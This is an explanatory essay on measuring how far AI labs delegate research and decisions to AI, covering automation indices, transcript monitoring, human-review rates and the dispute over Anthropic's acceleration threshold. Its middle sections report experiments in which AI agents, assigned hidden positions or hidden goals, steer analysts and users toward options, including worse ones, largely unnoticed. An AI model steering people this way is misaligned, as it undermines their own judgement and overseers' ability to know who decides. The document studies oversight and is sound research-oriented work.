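But the ratio measures running time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that 3.1 workdays are 24.8 hours of agent time, which several agents running at once can accumulate, and that the number does not mean one AI did three days of research in a day. The ratio would rise even if an agent spent all night repeating the same mistake, and if OpenAI made its agents twice as fast and gave them the same work, it would fall from 5.7 to 2.85.

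One large project can also dominate the ratio. According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That comes to 110,000 eight-hour agent workdays. In a hypothetical research organisation of 2,000 people who each work 20 days a month, the project would add 2.75 to the month's ratio, even if those people had not given up any decisions.

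OpenAI also sorted its agents' output, measured in tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process), into Epoch AI's categories. In January 2026, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, technical help and monitoring of training runs had grown noticeably, while high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output.

Token counts are a poor measure of AI's influence on planning, though. An agent might write 100,000 tokens of code and then a 50-token message, about 0.05% of its output, that persuades a researcher to drop the project. We would therefore expect planning to take up a small share of tokens whether or not AI had begun to influence the plans. Direct descriptions of how the labs work are better evidence. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. The *Technical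 primer* published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 30 November 2026 similarly describes people at AI companies as still setting priorities and judging which results to pursue.

### Work, review and decisions

Pistillo and colleagues separate three things that a lab can delegate: doing the work, reviewing it, and making decisions such as which question to study or whether to release a model. They read the public evidence as showing that the leading companies have delegated nearly all of the work, much of the review, and decision-making least of all. An overall percentage would hide these differences, which matter to anyone who wants to know who is in charge.

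Their summary concludes from the rise to 26% that companies are increasingly handing important decisions, including safety assessments and deployment, to AI agents. The figures don't establish this, because the 26% does not identify the tasks, and at AL4 a person still approves the output. The body of the same report states that consequential go/no-go decisions remain under human control. It also points out that Epoch AI's list leaves out some safety-critical decisions, such as whether to relax the monitoring of AI agents. A lab could hand that decision to AI without changing any rating on the list.

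The report is more convincing about what an average leaves out. Two labs might each have four lines of research, each made up of five tasks, with AI leading five of the 20 tasks, or 25%. In the first lab, those five are spread out, so people lead at least three tasks in every line. In the second, all five belong to one line, so AI leads everything from the choice of experiment to the analysis of the results. Both labs would publish the same 25%, but the second has a good deal more to worry about if that line concerns how to train the next model. Pistillo and colleagues recommend that companies report the automation level for each category of task and flag any line of research in which AI leads every category.

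Agents' abilities do vary by kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports results that OpenAI published in November. Agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. These success rates don't measure how much work labs delegate. But a lab that hands over tasks once AI can do them will end up delegating almost all of some kinds of work and hardly any of others.

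A task can count as successful even if a person intervened. In OpenAI's September figures, a person had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take someone four to eight hours.

### One transcript in a million

For the review of agents' work, Pistillo and colleagues make a striking estimate from numbers that Anthropic released separately. Their calculation goes as follows:

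1. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week. A transcript is the record of one agent's session.
2. These are roughly one or two out of every 1,000 transcripts, so the total must be between 50 million and 100 million a week.
3. People read about 50 of the flagged transcripts.
4. Fifty out of 50 million is one in a million, or 0.0001%. Fifty out of 100 million is one in two million, or 0.00005%.

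The arithmetic is sound, but the result counts only safety reviews that take place after an agent has acted, on the company's most-used internal platform. Engineers who read Claude's code before merging it and researchers who tell an agent to try something else are also supervising, but the 50 doesn't include their work. Anthropic also has a system that checks agents' actions before they happen. According to IT之家, that system examined more than a billion decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000.

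The choice of total makes a large difference here too. Fifty in 100,000 flagged transcripts is one in 2,000, which is 500 to 1,000 times the share of all transcripts. The percentage of all transcripts is tiny mostly because agents now produce so many. Nobody at Anthropic ever read tens of millions of transcripts a week.

A complete count of what people read would not measure how well they control the agents. Fifty well-chosen transcripts might include every serious problem of the week, or the monitors might have missed the worst one. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flaws in agents' work and reporting the share that gets past both the monitors and the people. American airport security does something similar by adding fake images of weapons to screeners' X-ray displays.

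### Automation and augmentation in conversations

The Anthropic Economic Index covers a much larger group, the users of Claude. It uses Claude to sort conversations into two broad types. In automation, the user hands over a task and Claude carries it out. In augmentation, the user works with Claude, for example by asking for feedback, learning about a subject or revising a draft together.

Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported in February that the first edition found 57% augmentation and 43% automation. AllMind's *Anthropic Economic Index*, a summary of the September 2025 edition, reports that automation had overtaken augmentation and that "directive" conversations, in which the user delegates a whole task with little discussion, had risen from 27% to 39%. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that augmentation was back to just over half of conversations on Claude.ai,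 its chat website.

If this is a record of delegation, people handed more over to AI for half a year and then took some of it back. That is possible, but changes to Anthropic's products probably account for part of the second reversal. A new feature can change how people interact with a chatbot even if they want the same things from it. A new product can also draw some users away from the website. Suppose 500 of every 1,000 conversations are automation, and 100 of those come from programmers who then move to a separate coding tool. Automation's share of the website's conversations falls from 50% to 44%, even though the programmers may be delegating more than before.

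Businesses that build Claude into their own software through its programming interface show a different pattern. According to AllMind, automation made up 77% of this use in September 2025, and it still dominated in January 2026. A trend based only on website data would miss this part of delegation.

Outsiders have begun to check what such an index leaves out. MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026) describes the AI Observatory, an independent project that combined seven existing datasets to study 24,521 conversations that about 5,000 people had agreed to share. When the project applied Anthropic's filter for work-related use, it lost 48% of the material, and a disproportionate amount of what was removed was personal or sensitive. People who agree to share their conversations may not be typical, so the 48% figure may not hold for Claude's users in general. But an index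 of work tasks is not designed to find decisions about health, money or family, which are among those where a loss of control would matter most to the person concerned.

We also learn little about who decides from the two types. Someone who asks Claude to translate a menu is automating a task but gives up nothing important. If someone discusses a marriage with Claude for three hours and then does what it recommends, they are probably augmenting under this classification.

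### Conversations that could lead people astray

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) used Claude to rate about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for three risks: that the user would come away with a distorted view of reality, would make value judgements that were not really their own, or would act against their own values. Claude rated each risk from none to severe. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud worked on both this paper and *Gradual Disempowerment*.

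Severe ratings were rare in the sample of 1.5 million conversations, at about one in 1,300 for distorted beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. The rates were much higher when people talked about relationships or lifestyle. Some users appeared to send messages that Claude had written for them unchanged, on matters such as a quarrel with a partner.

As with the automation levels, the frequency depends on the cut-off. Mild risks appeared in about one conversation in 50 to 70, and the most common severe risk in fewer than one in 1,000. The ratings also concern potential effects. A conversation can encourage a false belief that the person never adopts, and a transcript usually ends before the person acts.

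Users in the study gave better feedback to conversations with a higher potential for disempowerment. If the ratings of that potential are right, users tended not to see the problem, or did not mind it, and the study detected what their own impressions did not. That supports the objection from counting against the worry that small losses of control must go undetected. It doesn't show how many such conversations a society can have before its people are no longer running it.

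### An AI that grades its maker's work

Claude produced the ratings in all three of Anthropic's projects. Using an AI grader has advantages, since no team of people could read 1.5 million private conversations, and few outsiders could see an AI company's internal messages. But in the R&D Automation Index, Claude judges how much Claude did, and the separate grader is another Claude model. If Claude tends to overrate the importance of its own contributions, the investigator and the grader may both do so.

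The records could bias the result in the same direction. An agent logs every step it takes, while a researcher who solves a problem away from their desk may leave only one line on Slack. A grader that sees only these records would then give AI too much credit, even if it read them perfectly.

A small error rate can matter a great deal near a cut-off. Suppose AI leads 20% of the work, and the grader mislabels a tenth of that work and a tenth of the rest. The grader will correctly count 18% of all the work as led by AI and wrongly add 8%, so the published figure will be 26%.

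The February result is some evidence against this. If the same grader had made that many mistakes then, it would have rated AI as leading about 10% of the work even if the true share was zero. The index gave less than 1%, so the grader can't have rated many lower-level tasks too high in February. By August, however, more tasks may have been close to the line between AL3 and AL4, where mistakes are easiest to make. The rise is therefore probably real, but its size is less certain.

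Anthropic may have reasons to want either a high figure, which could impress customers and investors, or a low one, which could calm regulators. People who don't work for the company should therefore grade a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. They should also grade some tasks from February, so that a change in the grader isn't mistaken for a change in the work.

Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, give them access to its internal data, and have them monitor measures such as this one. Outsiders may still have to take much of what these evaluators report on trust. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had early access of this kind for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. That question bears on a threshold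 in Anthropic's safety policy. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers who disagree with METR's cannot use the records to test another.

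## Experiments on noticing gradual change and on approving AI proposals

The objection from counting depends on someone looking at a company's record of delegation and noticing when something important has changed. If nobody does, even a perfect record is of little use. The record also has to name the right decision-maker, and when a person approves an AI system's proposal, most records name the person. Experiments bear on both problems, although the studies of noticing gradual change are about the climate.

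### The same warming on two charts

In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), Liu, Snell, Griffiths and Dubey tested whether the type of data on a chart affects how serious a gradual trend seems. Part of the idea came from Princeton, New Jersey, where the local lake had not frozen over for several years in a row. According to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the team's account of the research, residents felt the loss of skating and hockey on the ice, though they might have overlooked slightly warmer winters.

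Participants saw the climate history of a fictional town. One group saw a chart of winter temperatures (continuous data), and the other saw whether the lake had frozen each winter (binary data). The researchers generated the data so that the two trends were equally strong. Both groups then rated how much climate change had affected the town, how much its temperature had changed and how much less often the lake froze.

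Across experiments with 799 people, those who saw binary data about lakes rated the impact higher than those who saw temperatures (Cohen's d = 0.40, 95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.40 means that a random person from the lake group gives a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61% of the time. The effect is modest, but it also appeared when the team used real lakes and temperatures. The lake group even thought the temperature had changed more, though they had not seen any temperatures.

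Follow-up experiments with 398 people suggest an explanation. The researchers asked whether the data contained a noticeable shift and in which year the biggest shift occurred. People shown the binary chart were more likely to notice a shift and agreed more about its date. Since the underlying trend was gradual, Liu and colleagues call this an illusion of sudden change.

So two accurate records of equivalent trends can leave people with different views of how much has changed. A company that publishes whether its staff passed each year's drill without AI might cause more concern than one that publishes the percentage of output they restored. But someone has to choose the pass mark for a drill, whereas nobody chose the temperature at which water freezes. A pass/fail chart might therefore persuade people to stop delegating at a particular step without giving them a better reason to stop there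 than at the step before.

### How quickly unusual weather becomes normal

Weather stations record the temperature every day, and anyone can look it up. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) studied how long people in the United States keep remarking on unusual temperatures despite these records. They counted the posts about weather in each county and week among 2.18 billion Twitter posts from March 2014 to November 2016. They then compared places and times of year that had warmed or cooled by different amounts since 1981–1990, allowing for rain, cloud, humidity and the number of Twitter users.

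People posted more about weather that was unusual for the place and season, but the effect wore off. In the coldest quarter of the data, people in counties that had been unusually cold for more than five years in a row no longer posted more about the cold. This is consistent with people treating the weather of two to eight years ago as normal. The effect seemed to wear off even faster for unusual heat, though that estimate is less precise and comes only from humid places.

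One possible explanation is that people had adapted, for example by buying warmer coats, so that the cold no longer bothered them. To test this, Moore and colleagues measured how positive or negative people's language was in posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made the language more negative after five to ten years, so people seem to have stopped remarking on temperatures that continued to affect them.

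The paper also applies this changing idea of normal weather to climate projections under high emissions. In these projections, the United States becomes far hotter over the century than it was in 1981–2010, but the average year is only slightly warm compared with what people would by then consider normal, and 26% of years are cooler than expected.

Nobody in either study judged anything about AI. Applying the results to delegation assumes that people read charts of AI's share of work as they read climate charts, and that their idea of a normal amount of AI shifts the way their idea of normal weather shifts. If so, whether people notice delegation depends heavily on its speed. Suppose AI's share of some kind of work rises by one percentage point a year, and people compare it with the average of two to eight years earlier. It will always seem about five points above normal, even after it has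 risen by 50. The AI-generated share of Google's code rose by 50 points between 2024 and April 2026, which someone making the same comparison could hardly miss.

This kind of forgetting would therefore hide slow delegation much better than fast delegation. But people might get used to new tools within months, which would hide fast delegation too. Even people who notice a change may not act on it, and the lake experiments measured only what people thought of the change, not whether they did anything about it.

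### An AI agent with a randomly chosen opinion

In the second problem, a person signs off on work and it is unclear who made the decisions. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent favoured. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin reported the trial in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, which Anthropic summarised in *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (27 October 2026).

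Fifty professional analysts spent about an hour using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to estimate how much an advice programme had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative. They then had to recommend either extending the programme to all farms or ending it. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the choices they faced during the task, each with two defensible options.

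| Decision | One option | The other option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Change over time (difference-in-differences) | Levels, with statistical adjustment |
| Which farms to assess | Those enrolled in the programme | All members |
| How to weight the farms | Equally | By production |

These choices could easily determine the recommendation. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), the cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, and each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points.

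For every analyst and every decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly for that option, not to alter the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option. The analysts did not know that the agent had been assigned an option to favour.

A coin flip determined which option each analyst's agent favoured, and for each decision the researchers compared analysts whose agents favoured one option with a control group whose agents favoured the other. If the agents had no influence, analysts would agree with them 50% of the time by chance. They agreed 86% of the time, and an agent's support for an option raised the probability that an analyst chose it by 72 percentage points.

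The figure of 72 is the better estimate of the agent's effective influence, meaning how far a party's input changes the outcome, whoever formally decides. Suppose the agent settles 72% of the decisions and the analyst ignores it in the other 28%. The coin matches the analyst's own choice by chance in half of those, or 14%, which brings the total agreement to 86%.

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its support made a recommendation an estimated 17 points more likely, which was not statistically significant. However, the coin flips for the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the 72-point effect. It suggests that an agent can influence a conclusion through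 the steps before it, as the AI system in the hiring example influenced the manager's choice by screening the applications.

### What the analysts noticed

Most of the analysts remembered their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated an argument the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Surveying them about who had decided would have missed most of the agent's influence.

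The analysts may have found the arguments convincing, which is a normal way to reach a decision, but the coin determined which arguments they heard. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its view before the analyst had taken a position, and that in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When the agent disagreed with analysts who already had a view, 60% of them switched sides, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed.

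The trial has clear limits. It used only one task, the agent had instructions to take a side, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming. Almost a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers preregistered their analysis plan, but only after the first 17 analysts had begun.

An ordinary agent without instructions may also have preferences. In a separate check that KIberblick describes, an agent with no assigned side picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If many companies use this agent, their analysts will tend to reach the same conclusions, and there will be no comparison group of analysts using an opposite agent. The agent's influence could be just as large as in the trial, but nobody could see it in the companies' records.

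The trial also had a group of 11 people who worked without AI. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55% of their analyses, or six, had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of the analyses done with AI. Their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 with AI. The group was small, and 新智元 reports that its members chose to work without AI, so they might have done worse for other reasons. Still, it is quite possible that the agent both improved the work and took over most of the judgement in it.

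### Experiments with other comparison groups

In a University of Washington experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose between job applicants for 16 occupations, some of them with recommendations from a simulated AI system. Without AI, or with a system that had no racial preference, people chose white, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, people also favoured it, up to 90% of the time. An employer whose system had this bias could truthfully report that a person had made every choice.

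In both experiments the options were about equally good, so people lost little by following the AI. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour and colleagues in which one option was better than the rest. Its 233 participants rated four options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers were neutral and others had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option. Compared with the neutral advisers, those with a hidden goal shifted preferences towards worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. At least three quarters of the people they advised still called them helpful.

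AI advice does not always have such an effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), 572 people entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of it they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed what they decided. One plausible reason is that people already know how they feel about giving away their own money, while the analysts had no settled view on how to weight farms.

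An effect can also be hard to see in averages. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,500 people, 30 kinds of choice and a control group that did not chat with AI. Chatting with AI pulled people's decisions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. If people at both extremes move towards the middle, the average may stay the same while the group's decisions become less varied.

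Expertise seems to help people resist an AI agent's influence. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) describes a study in which 20 professionals used the same AI agent on a data-science test from a real hiring process. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, and they finished less as a result. With only 20 people, this is suggestive at best, and in the trial with the 50 analysts, experience did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. The two results may be compatible, because experts can find errors by checking, but the analysts were choosing between two defensible methods, so there was no error to find.

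### Formal and real authority

Economists had a theory of this situation before AI agents existed. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A manager may have the right to reject anything her staff propose, but if she knows much less than they do about the options, and their interests are reasonably close to hers, she often does best to approve what they suggest.

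In a simplified version of their model, the manager has probability E of learning enough to judge a decision herself, and her subordinate has probability e. If she is informed, she picks the option she prefers. If only the subordinate is informed, she approves his proposal. He therefore has real authority over a share (1 − E) × e of the decisions, though she has formal authority over all of them.

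AI can reduce E just by producing more proposals, for example when a manager has time to study ten a week properly and approves the rest on trust. The AI system that writes the proposals is always informed, so e is 1.

| Proposals per week | Share a person signs off | Share the manager judges for herself (E) | Share the AI system effectively decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
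| 40 | 100% | 25% | 75% |
| 200 | 100% | 5% | 95% |

If a company reported the share of decisions with human sign-off, the figure would be 100% in all three cases. The manager puts in the same effort throughout, studying ten proposals a week, and the rules about who decides stay the same.

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction to AI and argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off, and that some of this authority may belong to the company that sells the system. Park tested versions of an open model on business scenarios with and without alignment training, in which developers teach a model values such as honesty and avoiding harm. The version with this training was much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. A manager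 who approves such a system's proposals may be adopting priorities that the vendor set and that her prompts cannot fully change.

### Testing reviewers with deliberate flaws

Boudreaux's list of things to measure included how often people override AI recommendations. A low override rate alone is hard to interpret, because the reviewers may be inattentive or the AI system may make few mistakes.

Pistillo and colleagues suggest a version that avoids this problem. For decisions that it reserves for people, a company would mix deliberately flawed proposals with its AI agents' real ones and report the share of flawed proposals that people override. Because the company chooses the flaws, a fall in this rate can't be explained simply by the AI improving. American regulators already require something similar of clinical laboratories, which must analyse samples with known results alongside patients'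 samples, without being told those results.

Such a test also needs sound proposals for comparison, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would score 100%. Suppose reviewers override 60% of the flawed proposals and 10% of the sound ones. The difference of 50 percentage points shows how much their decisions depend on the quality of the proposal. The difference would be zero for a reviewer who approves everything or who rejects a tenth of proposals at random.

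The result depends heavily on which flaws are planted. Reviewers may catch every proposal with a missing budget and none with a subtle error in its safety analysis, so a company that wants a good score can plant easy flaws. Pistillo and colleagues also point out that such tests probably make reviewers look better than they are, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. Having outsiders design the flaws and keep their difficulty constant from year to year would help stop companies from choosing easy ones, but would do little about reviewers suspecting a test.

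Important decisions are often too rare to measure precisely how often people override flawed proposals. If people override 16 of 20, the rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. A lab that decides on very large training runs only a few times a year could not plant 20 flawed proposals among them without everyone noticing. It would have to use less important real decisions, or simulated ones, which reviewers may treat less seriously.

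The test would also miss some of AI's influence. The farming analysts chose between defensible options, so there was no flawed proposal to override, and a reviewer with a perfect score might still follow the AI on every question of judgement. To measure influence on those questions, a company could copy the trial by randomly varying which option its agents argue for. It could also ask reviewers, in a random sample of cases, to record their own view before seeing the proposal, and compare their final decisions with those in the other cases.

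The evidence at AI companies is poor. Apollo Research has planted failures in agents' work to test the automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but, according to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

In the hiring example, an AI system rejected 800 applicants, and the recruiter might have kept 100 of them. Experiments like these can estimate how many she would have kept. The employer could pick 80 of the 800 at random and mix them, unmarked, with the applications the recruiter normally reads. If she wanted to keep ten of the 80, the employer could estimate that AI had changed the result for about one in eight of the people it rejected. Counting the rejections in the log could not produce this estimate, even though the log contains all 800.

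## A measured threshold in use: the dispute over accelerated AI research

Anthropic has set a numerical threshold for the effect of AI on its own research. In November 2026, well-informed people disagreed about whether the company had crossed it.

The threshold is part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. In the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, one way to reach it is for AI to become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other way is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

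1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the rate it would expect, and at double the fastest "extended" rate it has observed, in the absence of significant AI contributions to the research.
2. It is plausible that this doubling is "substantially attributable" to the automation of research or engineering, and not to extra staff, computing power or general productivity, so that the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

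Under the policy's definition, progress has doubled if one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the baseline, the earlier rate used for comparison. A rate counts as extended if it lasted for at least three generations of models.

Crossing the threshold would not oblige Anthropic to stop. The firmest requirement it would trigger is an outside review of any risk report that covers such models and omits information important for judging the risk. Anthropic also promises to delay development if safety requires it, but only with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

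### Faster research and faster progress

The threshold measures an effect of delegation, not the share of work delegated. A lab could let AI lead most of its research, as measured by something like the R&D Automation Index, and progress no faster because the extra experiments all had to wait for the same computers. Another lab might double its pace by delegating just the one task that had been delaying the rest.

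Even the speed of the researchers is a different quantity. Anthropic merged eight times as much code per contributor per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, though it warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), giving a personal view that others at METR dispute, calculated that if the new code is as good as the old, coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's total output. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that staff in informal Slack polls said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

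Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why such large numbers can accompany a mere doubling of the rate of progress. In the policy's own example, more computing power and better algorithms each multiply a model's effective scale by 3 in a baseline year, for a combined factor of 9. Doubling the rate means achieving two years' growth in one, or a factor of 81. If computing power still contributes a factor of 3, algorithms must contribute 27, which is three years of algorithmic progress at the old rate.

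Cotra then assumes that algorithmic progress depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, so its rate is proportional to the square root of their product. Tripling the rate with the same computers takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten because new discoveries get harder to find. On these rough assumptions, a lab could speed up its researchers a great deal before coming near the threshold.

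### From "not yet" to "may imminently"

Anthropic stated in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company was less confident in this assessment than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

METR read a private version of the report, which was less definite. Brinsa writes that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

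Both descriptions of 1.97 are accurate, but only one makes the threshold sound distant. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it called an early warning threshold.

METR published this review on 5 November together with its main assessment, which put progress at about twice the earlier rate. Cotra reports that in the same week Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. Cotra wrote on 6 November that, based on the policy and METR's assessment, the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

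Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for applying the policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He added, "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much." On 5 December METR's home page still featured the November assessment and showed no newer assessment of Anthropic. Neither organisation seems to have announced a later verdict on the threshold.

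### How METR estimated the rate

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen interviews and internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from Epoch AI that combines results on many tests into one score. METR found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) puts the later slope at 29 points a year. The earlier slope must then have been about 15, and a doubling would require about 31.

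The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 1.5 to 2.8. It covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. METR's overall judgement, which also drew on evidence that Anthropic redacted, is less precise. Most of the team thought that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

The policy's second condition is that AI must be a plausible cause of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher at Anthropic said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks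 some of the speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts.

Readers cannot check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

### How the crossing date moves

Other ways of analysing the scores give quite different answers.

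| Method | Rate since the change, compared with before |
| --- | --- |
| METR's main analysis of the AECI | 1.9 times |
| METR's analysis with other assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks varies | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| dprkay's analysis with a one-off jump at Mythos Preview, then a steeper trend | 1.63 times |
| The same, with the steeper trend starting ten weeks later | 1.69 times |

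Mythos Preview, the first of a larger line of Anthropic models, scored so high that its results could reflect a single leap instead of a lasting change of pace. METR's newer data count against a leap alone, but dprkay found that a leap followed by a smaller acceleration also fits them well. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone who saw only public models would therefore probably date the crossing later.

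The choice of baseline can move the date by months. METR uses a trend over 19 months. Cotra describes the baseline as the twelve months before October 2025, and AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as "a year ago". The policy, however, calls for the fastest rate over at least three generations. METR acknowledged that a slow stretch before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it was.

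In an invented example, a lab is improving by 15 points a year in October 2025, and that rate rises by 1.25 points every month. If the baseline is 15, the lab reaches double the baseline in October 2026. If the baseline is instead the rate of its fastest three generations, say 18 points a year, the same research doesn't reach the required 36 until about the end of February 2027.

Whether the threshold has been crossed also depends on whether the doubling must last a year. dprkay guesses that Anthropic progressed at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice that rate only recently. If the split was eight months at 1.5 and four at 2, the past twelve months produced as much progress as 20 months at the old rate, short of the 24 needed for a doubling over the whole year. The rate would have doubled four months ago, but it would have to stay there for another eight months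 to complete a full year.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposes a more radical change of baseline in a comment on METR's assessment, since added to the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and nobody credited coding agents with that. Anthropic's change in late 2025 might be the same improvement arriving later. If the baseline is OpenAI's pace after 2024, as the fastest observed without much help from AI, Anthropic's present pace is faster but apparently nowhere near twice as fast.

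### Error, metric and wording

Measurement error accounts for part of the disagreement. Even people who accept the AECI, METR's baseline and a plain reading of the policy are left with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes values above and below 2. That interval is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, though more precise scores would narrow it.

Better scores would not settle which metric to use. METR found that most of its alternative assumptions about task difficulty fit the data about equally well but produced results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may reflect earlier Anthropic scores that were too low, which would exaggerate the company's later progress, or models that are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models are. An earlier analysis of Mythos Preview, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, raised the opposite worry, that Anthropic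 may optimise more for its internal tests and so inflate its scores. These numbers also come mostly from tasks with clear answers, but the policy refers to capabilities as a whole.

The policy's wording leaves further questions that no test score can answer. Cotra paraphrases "extended" progress as "sustained", and the policy makes "extended" more precise by requiring three generations. But Anthropic released Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, and the policy doesn't specify whether these are four generations or one. It also doesn't specify how much AI help is "significant", which determines when the baseline must end.

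The phrase "observe or expect" makes the first condition easier to meet, since a company that confidently forecasts a doubling has met it before the doubling happens. It is hard to say whether a company that "may imminently meet" the threshold already expects to meet it. The word "plausible" also makes the second condition easier to meet. METR's guess of 80% is uncertain, but it seems more than enough to make a large role for AI plausible, which is probably why Cotra had little trouble with the attribution.

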